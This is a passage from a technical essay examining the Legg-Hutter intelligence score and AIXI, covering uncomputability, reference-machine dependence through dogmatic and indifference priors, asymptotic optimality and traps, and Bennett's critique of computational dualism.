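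Legg and Hutter derived their score from an earlier ranking of agents, which Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that the score measures intelligence. The argument that it does depends on the informal definition of intelligence and on whether the formula captures that definition.

AIXI starts with the weights 2^(−K) and revises them as the history grows. After a history h, an environment's new weight is its old weight multiplied by the probability it gave to h and divided by the probability that ξ gave to h. In the two-round example, if going left gives a reward of 0, the weights of A and C fall to zero. B's weight rises from 0.125 to 0.2, and the environment that gives no reward has the other 0.8, so only going right can still bring a reward. AIXI then compares all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest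 expected total reward. It needs no instruction to explore, because it experiments whenever it expects the information to bring more reward than the experiment gives up.

Scoring a policy this way doesn't require rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function, which assigns a number to each whole history. An optimal policy still exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that histories differing only in the distant future have nearly the same utility.

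In their original version, Legg and Hutter drop discounting and write the bound as a maximum, but a total reward of at most 1 doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. The environment in which waiting once more before taking the reward always increases it meets their condition and has no best policy. The existence proof therefore doesn't cover their version, though the score still has a supremum.

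AIXI has the best average score, but it is not the best policy in every environment. In the example, the policy with the top score earns nothing in B in the first round. Researchers once conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, but *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that this fails for some priors.

### What the score ignores

The weights, revisions and comparisons in AIXI's description only specify a function from histories to actions, not a mechanism for computing it. Anything that computed the same function would get the same score. Legg and Hutter accept this even for Block's machine. If a system does well across a huge range of environments, they "simply do not care" whether it runs a clever algorithm or looks everything up in a gigantic table.

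For the same reason, the score ignores time, memory and energy. The environment waits for each action, so an agent that takes a billion years to reply scores as well as one that gives the same replies at once. Some other definitions do include limited resources, such as Ray Kurzweil's, which defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources, including time, optimally to achieve goals. Legg and Hutter consider such conditions either superfluous or wrong. If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, the condition is superfluous because every agent faces them anyway. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. And if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

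The rat example shows that intelligence isn't the same as using few resources, but it doesn't show that speed is irrelevant. Most people would say that someone who needs a century to find a good reply in conversation lacks some part of intelligence. Leaving out speed matters less for an upper bound than for a ranking, because ignoring resource use can only raise the bound. Real agents still fall below it, though perhaps very far below. The score does reflect how efficiently an agent learns, because an agent that learns from fewer observations collects more reward.

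### Why no program reaches the bound but programs get close

No program implements AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *On the Computability of AIXI* that AIXI's actions aren't even *limit computable*. A function is limit computable if some program can keep revising its guess and eventually settle on the right answer, even if nobody can tell when it has settled.

A program's score can still be arbitrarily close to AIXI's. Leike and Hutter prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* with a lookup table. Suppose γ is 0.9 and we want a program that scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

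1. Choose a number of rounds, k, after which less than 1% of the discount weight remains. Since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097, 44 rounds are enough.
2. Store in a table the action that AIXI would take after each history it could meet in those 44 rounds. There are finitely many actions and observations, so the table is finite.
3. After round 44, always take the same action, whatever happens.

This policy and AIXI differ in value by at most the remaining discount weight, here 0.0097, as with the diner's policies that agree for fifty evenings. Because the gap is below 0.01 in every environment, it is also below 0.01 in a weighted average whose weights sum to at most 1. The policy is computable because a program can contain any finite table, and a longer table makes the maximum gap smaller. The same proof works for any other policy in place of AIXI, so computable policies come arbitrarily close to every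 score that any policy achieves. Mathematicians call their scores *dense* in the set of all scores.

Legg and Hutter's version does not discount rewards, so the argument needs another step. A finite set of environments carries nearly all the weight, and the rest can be ignored. In each environment in this set, a policy's expected total reward is finite, so the policy collects nearly all of it by some round. A table that lasts until the latest of these rounds scores almost as well as the policy.

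The proof shows that some program contains the right table of actions for the 44 rounds, but not how to fill the table in. No general method can produce such tables, because finding a policy within a given distance of the optimum is undecidable. The table would also be very large. Even with only two possible combinations of observation and reward per round, it has about 18 trillion entries, and with ten it has about 10⁴³.

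In 2007, Legg and Hutter thought it conceivable that some theorem limited computable agents to a lower maximum score than AIXI's. They added that if feasible machines had such a limit and people scored above it, that would prove that human thought has an uncomputable element. The density result rules out a maximum below AIXI's for computable agents in general. It doesn't rule one out for machines that could actually be built, since "computable" allows any finite amount of time and memory.

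Hutter's computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, shows how much computation this can take. It picks each action by drawing on all programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per action. Hutter shows that, by a suitable formal ordering, it is superior to any other agent within those limits. But its own computing time is of the order of t × 2ˡ, which for programs of up to 100 bits is about 10³⁰ times the time limit for the other agents.

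### Why the best score is below 1 and the worst above 0

In the discounted version, the value in any one environment lies between 0 and 1, but no policy can score 0 or 1 overall. One computable environment, which Leike and Hutter call heaven, gives a reward of 1 in every round whatever the agent does, and another, hell, always gives 0. Both have short descriptions and positive weights. If each had a complexity of five bits, and so a weight of 1/32, even the worst policy would score at least 0.031 or so because of heaven, and even AIXI could score no more than about 0.969 because of hell.

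The policy that minimises reward gets the lowest score. Leike and Hutter point out that minimising reward is as hard as maximising it, because replacing each reward r with 1 − r turns one task into the other. An agent that acts at random would score higher than this skilled minimiser, which is awkward for a measure of intelligence but doesn't affect the upper bound.

Scores needn't be spread evenly either. Suppose an environment with 99.9% of the weight gives the agent either maximum reward forever or zero reward forever, depending on its first action. Every policy with a definite first action then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001, so a score of 0.9 isn't 90% of the way to perfect intelligence in any useful sense.

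### How its defenders see it now

In 2003 Hutter wrote that there were strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and described the theory as having no adjustable parameters. The current textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024), still calls AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior".

*From AGI to ASI*, published in June 2026, also treats AIXI as the formal limit of machine intelligence, though its support is not independent because Legg and Hutter are among its authors. Genewein and colleagues describe a continuum from systems about as capable as a typical person, through superintelligence that outperforms large groups of experts at almost everything, to AIXI. They use the score to argue that this scale continues well beyond human ability and has an endpoint, not to place systems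 on it.

Genewein and colleagues point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison with a trained language model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, they say, a more specialised system could beat it on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI is only guaranteed to do better as the set grows towards all computable tasks. They also say that applying the bound requires choosing a discounting scheme, because there is no uniquely best way to trade earlier rewards against later ones. This form of the bound therefore depends on a parameter that Legg and Hutter had tried to eliminate.

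They also list other shortcomings. Averaging over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours, but restricting the worlds would require strong assumptions. AIXI also can't represent itself, or another agent like it, as part of the world, because it considers only computable environments and is uncomputable. Recent work on embedded agents tries to fix this.

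Genewein and colleagues say that people often treat the choice of reference machine as irrelevant in the limit, but that it may cause problems in practice. Leike (2016) had already gone much further in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calling the score "entirely subjective" because it depends on the prior.

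## Why the maximum depends on the reference machine

Two universal machines can need programs of different lengths for the same environment, so its weight can differ between them. This difference in length is tolerable where only description length matters. Ray Solomonoff, who introduced algorithmic probability in the 1960s, called a machine U universal if for every machine V there is a string v such that U, given v followed by any program x, does whatever V does with x alone. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) traces this definition through his papers. The string v works as a translator. If it is 200 bits long, anything V can print needs at most 200 more bits on U than on V. Translators exist in both directions between universal machines, so the complexities of a string on two such machines never differ by more than a constant that is the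 same for every string, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

### Prediction and action

The theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can affect prediction. Suppose a program produces an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, and a predictor with a universal prior guesses each digit before seeing it. According to Leike and Hutter, the number of wrong guesses is at most a multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, so changing the machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. That constant can be very large. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the bounds as "finite but arbitrarily large" for any particular sequence. But because the number of errors is finite, the predictor eventually stops making them.

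The errors end because the predictor sees the next digit whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't. If its prior makes an action look much worse than it is, AIXI may never take that action, and then nothing in its history will correct the prior. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem is possible for AIXI.

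Suppose the diner who chooses between pizza and pasta doesn't know the rewards in advance and is convinced that ordering pasta once would ruin every later dinner. The diner orders pizza every night, earns 1 the first night and 0.6 every night after that, and soon predicts the 0.6 perfectly. Alternating would earn an average of 0.75 a night, but ordering pizza gives the diner no evidence about pasta.

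### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter show that a universal prior can produce this conviction about any computable policy π. They start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ and define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ for as long as the agent does what π would do. After the first departure from π, ν gives a reward of 0 for ever. They then combine the two, with a small positive number ε:

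ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Because ξ gives every computable environment positive weight, the new mixture does too, so it is also universal. Leike and Hutter call its prior *dogmatic*. With ε = 0.01, it works as follows.

1. The weights of ν and ξ are 0.5 and 0.005, so ν has 99.01% of the total and ξ has 0.99%.
2. After each round, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability that ν or ξ gave to what happened. While the agent follows π, these probabilities are equal, so the shares stay at 99.01% and 0.99%, even after a million rounds.
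3. If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ give the same expected value. If it departs, ν gives 0 and ξ gives at most 1, so the expected value is at most 0.0099.
4. Following π is therefore the only optimal action whenever the agent expects more than 0.01 from it.

For any ε, the shares are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε), and the second is smaller than ε. The agent reasons correctly from its prior, which gives it excellent reason not to run the one experiment that would show the prior to be wrong.

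The condition in step 4 matters. If π is "pasta every night", the diner earns 0 from the second night on, learns to expect almost nothing, and eventually has so little to lose that they try pizza. If π is "pizza every night", the diner learns to expect about 0.6 and never switches.

An agent can fail even at a prediction task if it has to act on its predictions. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and the policy π gets every third digit right. AIXI with a prior dogmatic about π also gets a third right, while an agent that guessed at random would get half. AIXI can tell from its rewards which guesses were wrong, but it expects to lose all future reward if it departs from π. An agent that maximises only the next reward succeeds at this task, because later punishment doesn't affect its choices.

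In some sets of environments, a dogmatic prior does no lasting harm. A Bayesian agent ends up acting optimally if it considers only environments where every state can be reached from every other, and if its horizon grows without limit. But the Legg–Hutter score covers all computable environments, and in many of those an agent can make mistakes that it can't undo.

### The indifference prior

The second construction is for an agent that cares about only a fixed number of rounds, m. Suppose it has two actions, left and right. Leike and Hutter build a new universal machine that reads the first m bits of every program as a key, one for each round, and runs the rest on the old machine. If the bit for a round is 1, the new machine swaps left and right before passing on the agent's action.

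All keys have the same length, so they all have the same weight. Whatever the agent does, the old machine is equally likely to receive left or right. The agent can't learn to compensate, because the bits for earlier rounds don't help predict the bits for later ones. For example, suppose an environment lasts one round and gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The new machine gives equal weight to a copy with the rewards swapped, so either action has an expected reward of 0.5. Every policy therefore reaches the upper bound.

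This machine is artificial. All its programs are longer than m bits, and the result no longer holds if the agent's lifetime increases while the machine stays the same. But Leike and Hutter point out that prediction has a similar weakness. If the shortest program for a sequence is longer than m bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer than m errors in the first m guesses. Prediction and action differ most clearly when time is unlimited, because the predictor then recovers from any universal prior, while the dogmatic agent may not.

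### What happens to the score

Each machine still has a highest Legg–Hutter score, but the policies that come near it differ between machines. In the earlier example with three one-round environments, going left scored 0.275 and going right 0.225, so left was optimal. If we add an environment in which going left first leads to hell (a reward of 0 for ever) and going right first leads to heaven (a reward of 1 for ever), give it a weight of 0.999 and multiply the old weights by 0.001, going right becomes optimal.

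| First action | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.275 | 0.001 × 0.275 = 0.000275 |
| Right | 0.225 | 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.225 = 0.999225 |

The previously optimal policy now has almost the lowest possible score. Leike and Hutter prove that this can happen to AIXI whichever reference machine defines it. For every ε > 0, there is another universal prior under which that AIXI scores at most ε, while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε.

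Multiplying the old weights by 0.001 corresponds to adding about ten bits to every old program, because 2⁻¹⁰ is about 0.001. In the theory of Kolmogorov complexity, ten bits is negligible. A kind of invariance also holds for scores, since no policy's new score can be less than a thousandth of its old one. But scores lie between 0 and 1, so this bound still allows a score to fall from nearly 1 to about 0.001. A constant number of prediction errors matters less as a sequence grows, but no similar growth makes a constant factor in a score matter less.

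One can also keep the score fixed and change the agent. Some computable policies score close to the minimum, and so does AIXI with a prior that is dogmatic about one of them. But every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the maximum under some universal prior. If the agent has a finite lifetime, then for every policy there is a universal prior that makes that policy the only optimal one.

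So the maximum fails the demand for objectivity, which is Bennett's reason for looking for a different kind of bound.

### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

Comparing policies without weighting the environments would avoid the problem. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal over all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. However, Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in this sense, so the property doesn't distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

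In the coin game, a policy that always guesses one head does better than a policy that always guesses zero. But another computable environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on if the first guess is zero, and 0 otherwise, so the policy that guesses one gets nothing there. Leike and Hutter call this a "buddy environment" of the policy that always guesses zero.

For any policy that outperforms π in some environment, the general proof constructs a "buddy" environment in which π does better. The two policies must act differently after some history that both can reach. The buddy environment reproduces the observations and rewards of that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever if it takes any other. Both policies receive the same rewards until their actions differ, and π then receives all the remaining discounted reward. The buddy's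 program needs to contain only one finite history and one action, so it exists even if π is uncomputable.

The frontier over all computable environments therefore includes every policy, good or bad. Considering only simpler environments doesn't help much, because the buddy environments need only finitely many states. Excluding them would require choosing another rule.

### The search for a natural machine

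One could object that the machines behind these results are perverse and nobody would use them. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to make this objection precise. In his example of a bad machine, s is a string of a million coin tosses. The machine prints s if its input is 0, and if the input begins with 1, it runs the rest of the input on an ordinary machine. It is universal, but it gives s a probability of more than 1/2, whereas the ordinary machine gives s a probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰.

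The bad machine needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million to imitate the bad one, because it has to be given s. Müller therefore considered a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the machine reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine, as the bad machine behaves like the ordinary one after reading a 1. If the walk visited each machine with a stable long-run frequency, these frequencies would measure naturalness, and perverse machines would be rare.

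Müller shows that no such frequencies exist by constructing an endless chain of universal machines. The first turns into the second with a probability of 1/2, the second into the third with 3/4, the third into the fourth with 7/8, and so on. The product of all these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that reaches the chain has at least that chance of never leaving it. He compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine mostly imitates slightly modified copies of itself.

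Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but somebody has to choose the set. Müller proves that if one set works, so does any set obtained from it by renaming all the outputs in a computable, reversible way. For example, a physicist who describes a box of gas as a string can list the positions or the velocities first, and no property of the gas makes either order preferable. Müller concludes that no attempt can completely remove the dependence on the reference machine. Choosing the simplest encoding would not remove it either, because comparing the simplicity of encodings again requires a machine.

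A more modest aim is to exclude the worst machines without singling out a best one. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes from Leike and Hutter's work that any classes of machines with properties desirable for induction can't allow arbitrary weights. One possible test requires short translators in both directions between the proposed machine and an ordinary one, U. Leike and Hutter give upper bounds on the lengths of these translators for their own machines. In the table, K is the length of a description on U.

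| Prior | Bits to run its machine on U | Bits to run U on its machine |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, for m rounds | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic, for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

The test would work well against the indifference prior, at least if a long lifetime really does require a long translator, but it works badly against the dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, U needs at most seven extra bits on the dogmatic machine, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a short description, so both translators are short. The test would therefore admit a machine on which doing nothing is optimal unless its prospects are very poor. Leike and Hutter's more basic objection is that the test only moves the choice to the machine U.

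### Symmetric priors

One can also restrict the weights directly. Leike and Hutter mention a proposal by Legg and Veness (2013) for a "symmetric" universal prior, under which a policy that acts at random scores 1/2. One way to do this is to give each environment the same weight as its mirror image, in which every reward r becomes 1 − r. A policy that ignores its rewards then scores as far above 1/2 in one environment as it does below 1/2 in the other, so it averages 1/2.

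This rules out the heaven and hell example, because the environment in which going left leads to hell must have the same weight as one in which it leads to heaven. The first action then makes almost no difference. But a symmetric prior can still be chosen to favour particular actions in later rounds. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 in the first round, then 1 for ever if the second action is left and 0 for ever if it is right. Its mirror image gives 0 in the first round, then 0 for ever if the second action is left and 1 for ever if it is right.

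One policy goes left after a reward of 1 and right after a reward of 0. Another does the reverse. With γ = 0.9 and nearly all the weight divided equally between the two environments, the first policy scores about 0.95 and the second about 0.05. Exchanging left and right in both environments gives another symmetric prior and swaps the two scores. Symmetry therefore fixes the score of the random policy but doesn't determine which policies are best. Whether any other condition could make the weights neutral is an open question for every average over tasks.

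### Accepting a relative bound

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, which may still serve as a gold standard once somebody has chosen a reference machine. This position is consistent and sufficient for many theoretical purposes, but it leaves unanswered whether a bound exists without a choice that determines it. The discount factor is also a choice, but it describes a preference somebody might have, whereas few people prefer one universal Turing machine to another.

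Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the upper bound. They add that AIXI predicts using Solomonoff induction and inherits its guarantee of making the fewest prediction mistakes on average over all computable environments. This guarantee is compatible with everything above. The dogmatic agent may predict what it sees very well, and *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* notes that predictions can be optimal even when decisions are arbitrarily poor.

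### Learning to act optimally

Perhaps an agent should be judged by whether it eventually learns to act well, wherever it is. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) defines two versions of this standard, neither of which uses weights or a reference machine. Both compare the value of the agent's policy from its current position with the best value available from there. A policy is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if the gap shrinks to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over all rounds so far shrinks to zero, which allows the agent to keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

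AIXI doesn't meet even the weak version, as Laurent Orseau showed in 2010. The strong version excludes every policy that makes no random choices. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a theorem that no such policy, AIXI included, can keep the gap below every tolerance smaller than 1/4 in the long run. A better option may become available after the agent has stopped checking, so the agent has to keep exploring. But exploring at fixed times loses an amount of reward that doesn't shrink.

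In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible and the weak version as the only achievable, non-trivial standard. In 2019, Cohen, Catt and Hutter achieved the strong version with a randomized policy in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. An agent that explores with probability 1/t in round t explores, on average, about seven times in the first thousand rounds and about fourteen times in the first million. It never stops exploring, but the probability that it explores in any given round goes to zero.

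Their agent, Inq, usually does what AIXI would do. Occasionally it takes a step of an "expedition", a plan chosen to reveal as much as possible about the environment, and it is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. With a suitable prior there is only a finite amount to learn, so exploration dies out and Inq's predictions become accurate for every course of action over any fixed number of rounds. A dogmatic prior can delay this but not prevent it, because Inq will sometimes depart from π and observe the result. The result holds for any choice of reference machine, provided that the horizon doesn't keep growing and that the prior has finite entropy and gives the true environment some weight.

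Very different designs can meet such standards. *Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and draws again. It is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions it as a remedy for AIXI's failure to converge. AIQI, the agent in Kim and Lee's paper, doesn't model the environment. It predicts the total reward that would follow each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random at a small fixed rate. Its settings can be chosen so that its gap eventually stays within any given tolerance.

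AIQI's guarantee requires that the possibilities AIQI considers include the correct prediction of its own future rewards, a condition called a *grain of truth*. The condition is circular because those rewards depend on AIQI's policy, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle.

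### Traps

Asymptotic optimality has a serious defect as a standard of good behaviour. It measures the gap between the agent's behaviour and the best possible behaviour from its current position, so an agent that has fallen into hell counts as optimal, since nothing it could do there would earn more. Leike and Hutter object that an agent can meet the weak version of this standard by walking into traps. They add that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent that adds phases of exploration to AIXI, has to take actions that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

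*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) turns this objection into a theorem. If the true environment offers no way to earn nearly the maximum reward forever, then for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated. This happens because an agent that can't rule out any computable environment has to keep trying everything, since anything it hasn't tried recently might now be the best option.

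The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and in the long run does at least as well as the mentor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes another agent that defers to mentors less and less often. This agent is cautious because, under its open-minded prior, any event that has never happened might bring the lowest possible reward from then on. A similar fear traps a dogmatic agent, but here the fear applies to everything new and the mentors do the exploring. Such agents may be safer, but we can learn little about the best behaviour possible from Mentee's guarantee, which is a lower bound that depends on its mentor.

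Asymptotic optimality doesn't set a level either, because it ignores any finite number of rounds. An agent that did nothing for a trillion rounds and then started to follow Inq's policy would still be strongly asymptotically optimal. A person who made one decision a second for eighty years would make only about 2.5 billion, so nothing they did in their lifetime would affect whether they met the standard.

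## Describing agent and environment as one set of states

Bennett treats the failure of AIXI's optimality as a symptom of a wider mistake, which he calls *computational dualism*. Descartes thought that mind and body were separate substances that interacted through the pineal gland. In Bennett's view, AI researchers make a similar separation, with software as the mind, hardware as the body, and an interpreter (whatever reads and runs a program) in the role of the gland. His alternative describes the agent and its environment as one thing from the start.

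### The interpreter between program and world

Software does nothing until something runs it. If you type 2 + 3 × 4 into a calculator that works strictly from left to right, it shows 20. The same keystrokes give 14 on a calculator that multiplies first, so you can't tell whether they give the right answer without knowing which calculator it is.

Bennett writes the general case as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is a program, f₂ is its interpreter, and f₃ is the reality in which the program pursues its goals, including any body it has. Success depends on f₂(f₁), so a claim about f₁ alone holds only relative to f₂. *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett's doctoral thesis (2025), adds that there is a layer below hardware. A Python script needs an interpreter written in C, the C code becomes machine code, the machine code switches transistors, and physics determines how the transistors behave.

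He fixes this by reordering the formula as f₂(f₃(f₁)). The laws of nature are now the interpreter, the environment runs on those laws, and the mind is something that happens in the environment. The thesis numbers the layers in the opposite order and puts the body back between mind and environment, with physics as the outermost layer. The exact order seems to matter less than the underlying requirement to judge only the whole system.

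Describing agent and environment as one set of states fits *enactivism*, the view that thinking is something an organism does in and through its surroundings. On this view, when people work out a sum with pen and paper, the writing is part of the thinking.

### What Leike and Hutter's result supports

A universal machine can run programs, as the calculators do, or it can be used to measure how long programs are. Leike and Hutter's theorems use it only to measure length, which sets the weights in the prior. One of Bennett's own examples also concerns program length. A programming language with a built-in command for Fibonacci numbers needs only a very short program to output the first hundred, while a language without the command needs a longer program to produce the same output.

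No program computes AIXI, so it isn't a program that needs an interpreter. A computable approximation of AIXI would take the same actions and get the same score on any laptop that runs it correctly, as long as the prior is unchanged. Changing the prior can change both, even on the same laptop.

Bennett compares an AIXI built on one machine and scored on another to an agent engaged in one reality while a different reality determines its success. The comparison is accurate if "reality" means what the agent expects, because AIXI plans for environments weighted according to one machine and is tested on environments weighted according to the other. But an agent that was part of its world would also face this mismatch between expectations and test if it had to generalise from limited experience.

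The thesis also misdescribes the Legg–Hutter score as rating agents more highly when a shorter program describes their behaviour. The score depends on descriptions of environments, not of agents. Bennett also claims that Pareto optimality is trivial only if one can change part of the stack. In a sense he is right, because if the environment is fixed, a policy is Pareto optimal only if it is optimal there. But a single fixed environment already had an upper bound. The problem was that the agent didn't know which environment it was in, and describing agent and environment as one system doesn't give it that knowledge.

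So Leike and Hutter's theorems support a narrower conclusion than Bennett draws, that nobody can call a policy best without specifying what it has to be best at. The calculators better support Bennett's charge of computational dualism. They count against attributing intelligence to the text of a program, but not against a bound over policies, which does not refer to programs. Bennett also rejects Geoffrey Hinton's idea of "immortal" computations that can move from one machine to another, arguing that a copy is a new instance and just as mortal. That may be true, but just as one can describe how a knight moves without a chess set, one can describe a policy without a computer to run it.

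A better reason to want a new description is that a bound isn't objective if it changes with where we draw the line between actions and observations. *Subjectivity, Bayesianism, and Causality* (2014) points out that classical decision theory assumes a clear-cut distinction between the two from the outset. But somebody has to draw that line, and the pen and paper example shows that it isn't obvious where.

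### States, facts and statements

Bennett begins with a set Φ of *states*. A state is a way the whole environment can be, and he assumes nothing about what it contains, not even objects or a time. He requires only that states differ from one another. Any set of states is a *declarative program*, which is true of the states in it and false of the rest. "The lamp is on", for example, is the set of all states in which the lamp is on. A program that is true of a state is a *fact* about that state. Four states would give sixteen programs, counting the empty set, but Bennett assumes infinitely many states.

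Since everything is then a matter of programs, he calls this a minimal form of *pancomputationalism*, the view that every physical system computes.

A body or machine can express only some sets of states. It has a *vocabulary*, normally a finite collection of facts. A *statement* is any selection of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true at once, meaning that at least one state belongs to all of them.

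A room could be described with a vocabulary of two facts, a ("the curtains are closed") and b ("the lamp is on"). Both can be true at once, so there are four statements: the empty statement, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, counts the empty statement as true in every state. A statement's *completions* are all the statements that contain everything in it, including the statement itself, and its *extension* is the set of those completions.

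| Statement | Meaning | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| { } | No commitment | { }, {a}, {b}, {a, b} |
| {a} | Curtains closed | {a}, {a, b} |
| {b} | Lamp on | {b}, {a, b} |
| {a, b} | Curtains closed and lamp on | {a, b} |

The statement {a} doesn't specify whether the lamp is on or off, and expressing "off" would take a third fact. If a and b could never hold together, {a, b} would not be a statement, and only three statements would remain.

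The thesis uses this to describe a NAND gate, the basic component from which one can build any computer. Its output is on unless both inputs are on. There are eight possible selections from the facts "first input on", "second input on" and "output on", but only seven are statements, because the gate rules out any state containing all three facts.

### Tasks and correct policies

A *task* consists of some statements, which are its inputs, and the completions of those statements that count as correct outputs. Suppose the lamp should be on whenever the curtains are closed. The input is {a}, its completions are {a} and {a, b}, and only {a, b} is correct.

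A *policy* is also a statement. Given an input, it permits any output that completes both the input and the policy. A policy is correct if it permits exactly the correct outputs over all the task's inputs. In symbols, this is E_I ∩ E_π = O, where E stands for an extension, I for the inputs, π for the policy and O for the correct outputs.

| Policy | Outputs permitted for input {a} | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
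| { } | {a}, {a, b} | No |
| {a} | {a}, {a, b} | No |
| {b} | {a, b} | Yes |
| {a, b} | {a, b} | Yes |

Two policies are correct for this task. The policy {b} allows more possibilities because it does not constrain the curtains, and Bennett's bound depends on preferring such "weak" policies.

Unlike a function that gives an action for every history, a policy in this sense may permit several outputs, any of which is acceptable, and has no built-in order of events. The vocabulary therefore has to include time. The diner who alternates pizza and pasta would need separate facts for "pizza on the first night", "pizza on the second night" and so on, and a finite vocabulary of this kind would cover only finitely many nights.

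Bennett's framework also has no rewards. An output is either correct or not, and he treats different degrees of success as different tasks. If a dinner plan has to be worth at least 0.75, only alternating with pizza first qualifies. Lowering the threshold to 0.7 makes it a different task, in which alternating with pasta first also qualifies. He calls the choice of correct outputs arbitrary and leaves open where the preferences behind it come from.

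These definitions don't include a mechanism. The policy {b} is correct whether a sensor, a timer or a person turns on the lamp. Bennett therefore describes his approach as purely behaviourist, although he still calls policies "causal intermediaries" between inputs and outputs.

### Whether a correct policy is a cause

Bennett uses "causal intermediary" to mean a constraint that picks out the correct outputs, whereas in ordinary speech the intermediary between closed curtains and a lit lamp would be a switch or a person. Both {b} and {a, b} pick out the correct outputs, so both are possible intermediaries. He thinks the weakest correct policy is most likely to be the real one.

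The usual modern test of causation is what would happen if somebody intervened. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) defines this as replacing the mechanism for X with a fixed value, regardless of X's direct causes. The philosopher James Woodward (2007) uses the same idea to define causation, saying that X causes Y if and only if some possible intervention on X, with no other intervention, would leave X and Y correlated.

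Bennett illustrates the test with a dog that howls whenever there is thunder and at no other time. The probability of thunder given a howl is 1, but making the dog howl does not raise the probability of thunder.

Correct policies don't have to pass this test. Suppose that in one house, closing the curtains switches the lamp on, and in another, switching the lamp on closes the curtains. Without interference, both houses have the curtains closed exactly when the lamp is on, and interfering can produce the other combinations in either. So both have the same four statements, with the same extensions and the same correct policies. If the lamp is on and somebody forces it off without touching anything else, the curtains stay closed in the first house and open in the second. We therefore can't infer the direction of causation from the correct policies. A correct output contains the policy {b}, so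 {b} is true if the output is true, but this is only a logical implication.

Bennett (2023), in *Emergent Causality and the Foundation of Consciousness*, argues that causal knowledge can nevertheless emerge from a formalism like this one:

1. An agent that acts has to distinguish events it has caused from events it has merely seen.
2. Pearl's do operator isn't essential for this, because an ordinary variable can record whether somebody has intervened.
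3. Variables are abstractions, ways of dividing up the world. Researchers have to list the possible interventions in advance only because they have already divided the world into variables.
4. A formalism that doesn't start with variables avoids this. "Initial conditions permitting", a learner will come to represent the interventions that matter to its goals, including its own.

Step 2 is sound but not new. In the thesis, Bennett credits Philip Dawid with making the same observation in 2002, and *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020) reports that Pearl himself adds an intervention variable for each variable he wants to intervene on. The step works for the two houses if the vocabulary also includes the facts n ("the lamp is off") and h ("somebody has forced the lamp and nothing else"). Then {a, n, h} is a statement in the first house, where the curtains can stay closed after somebody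 forces the lamp off, but not in the second, where they open. Logical relations can therefore carry causal information when the vocabulary contains the right facts.

Step 4 is harder to accept, because the definitions in the thesis assume some causation. Under them, an intervention can cause an event only if the statement describing the intervention contains the statement describing the event. For the event {b}, the interventions {b, h} and {b, r} both qualify, where r is "it is raining". Containment ensures that the event happens whenever the larger statement is true, but not that the event would otherwise not have happened. Bennett states that condition in words but doesn't include it in the formula.

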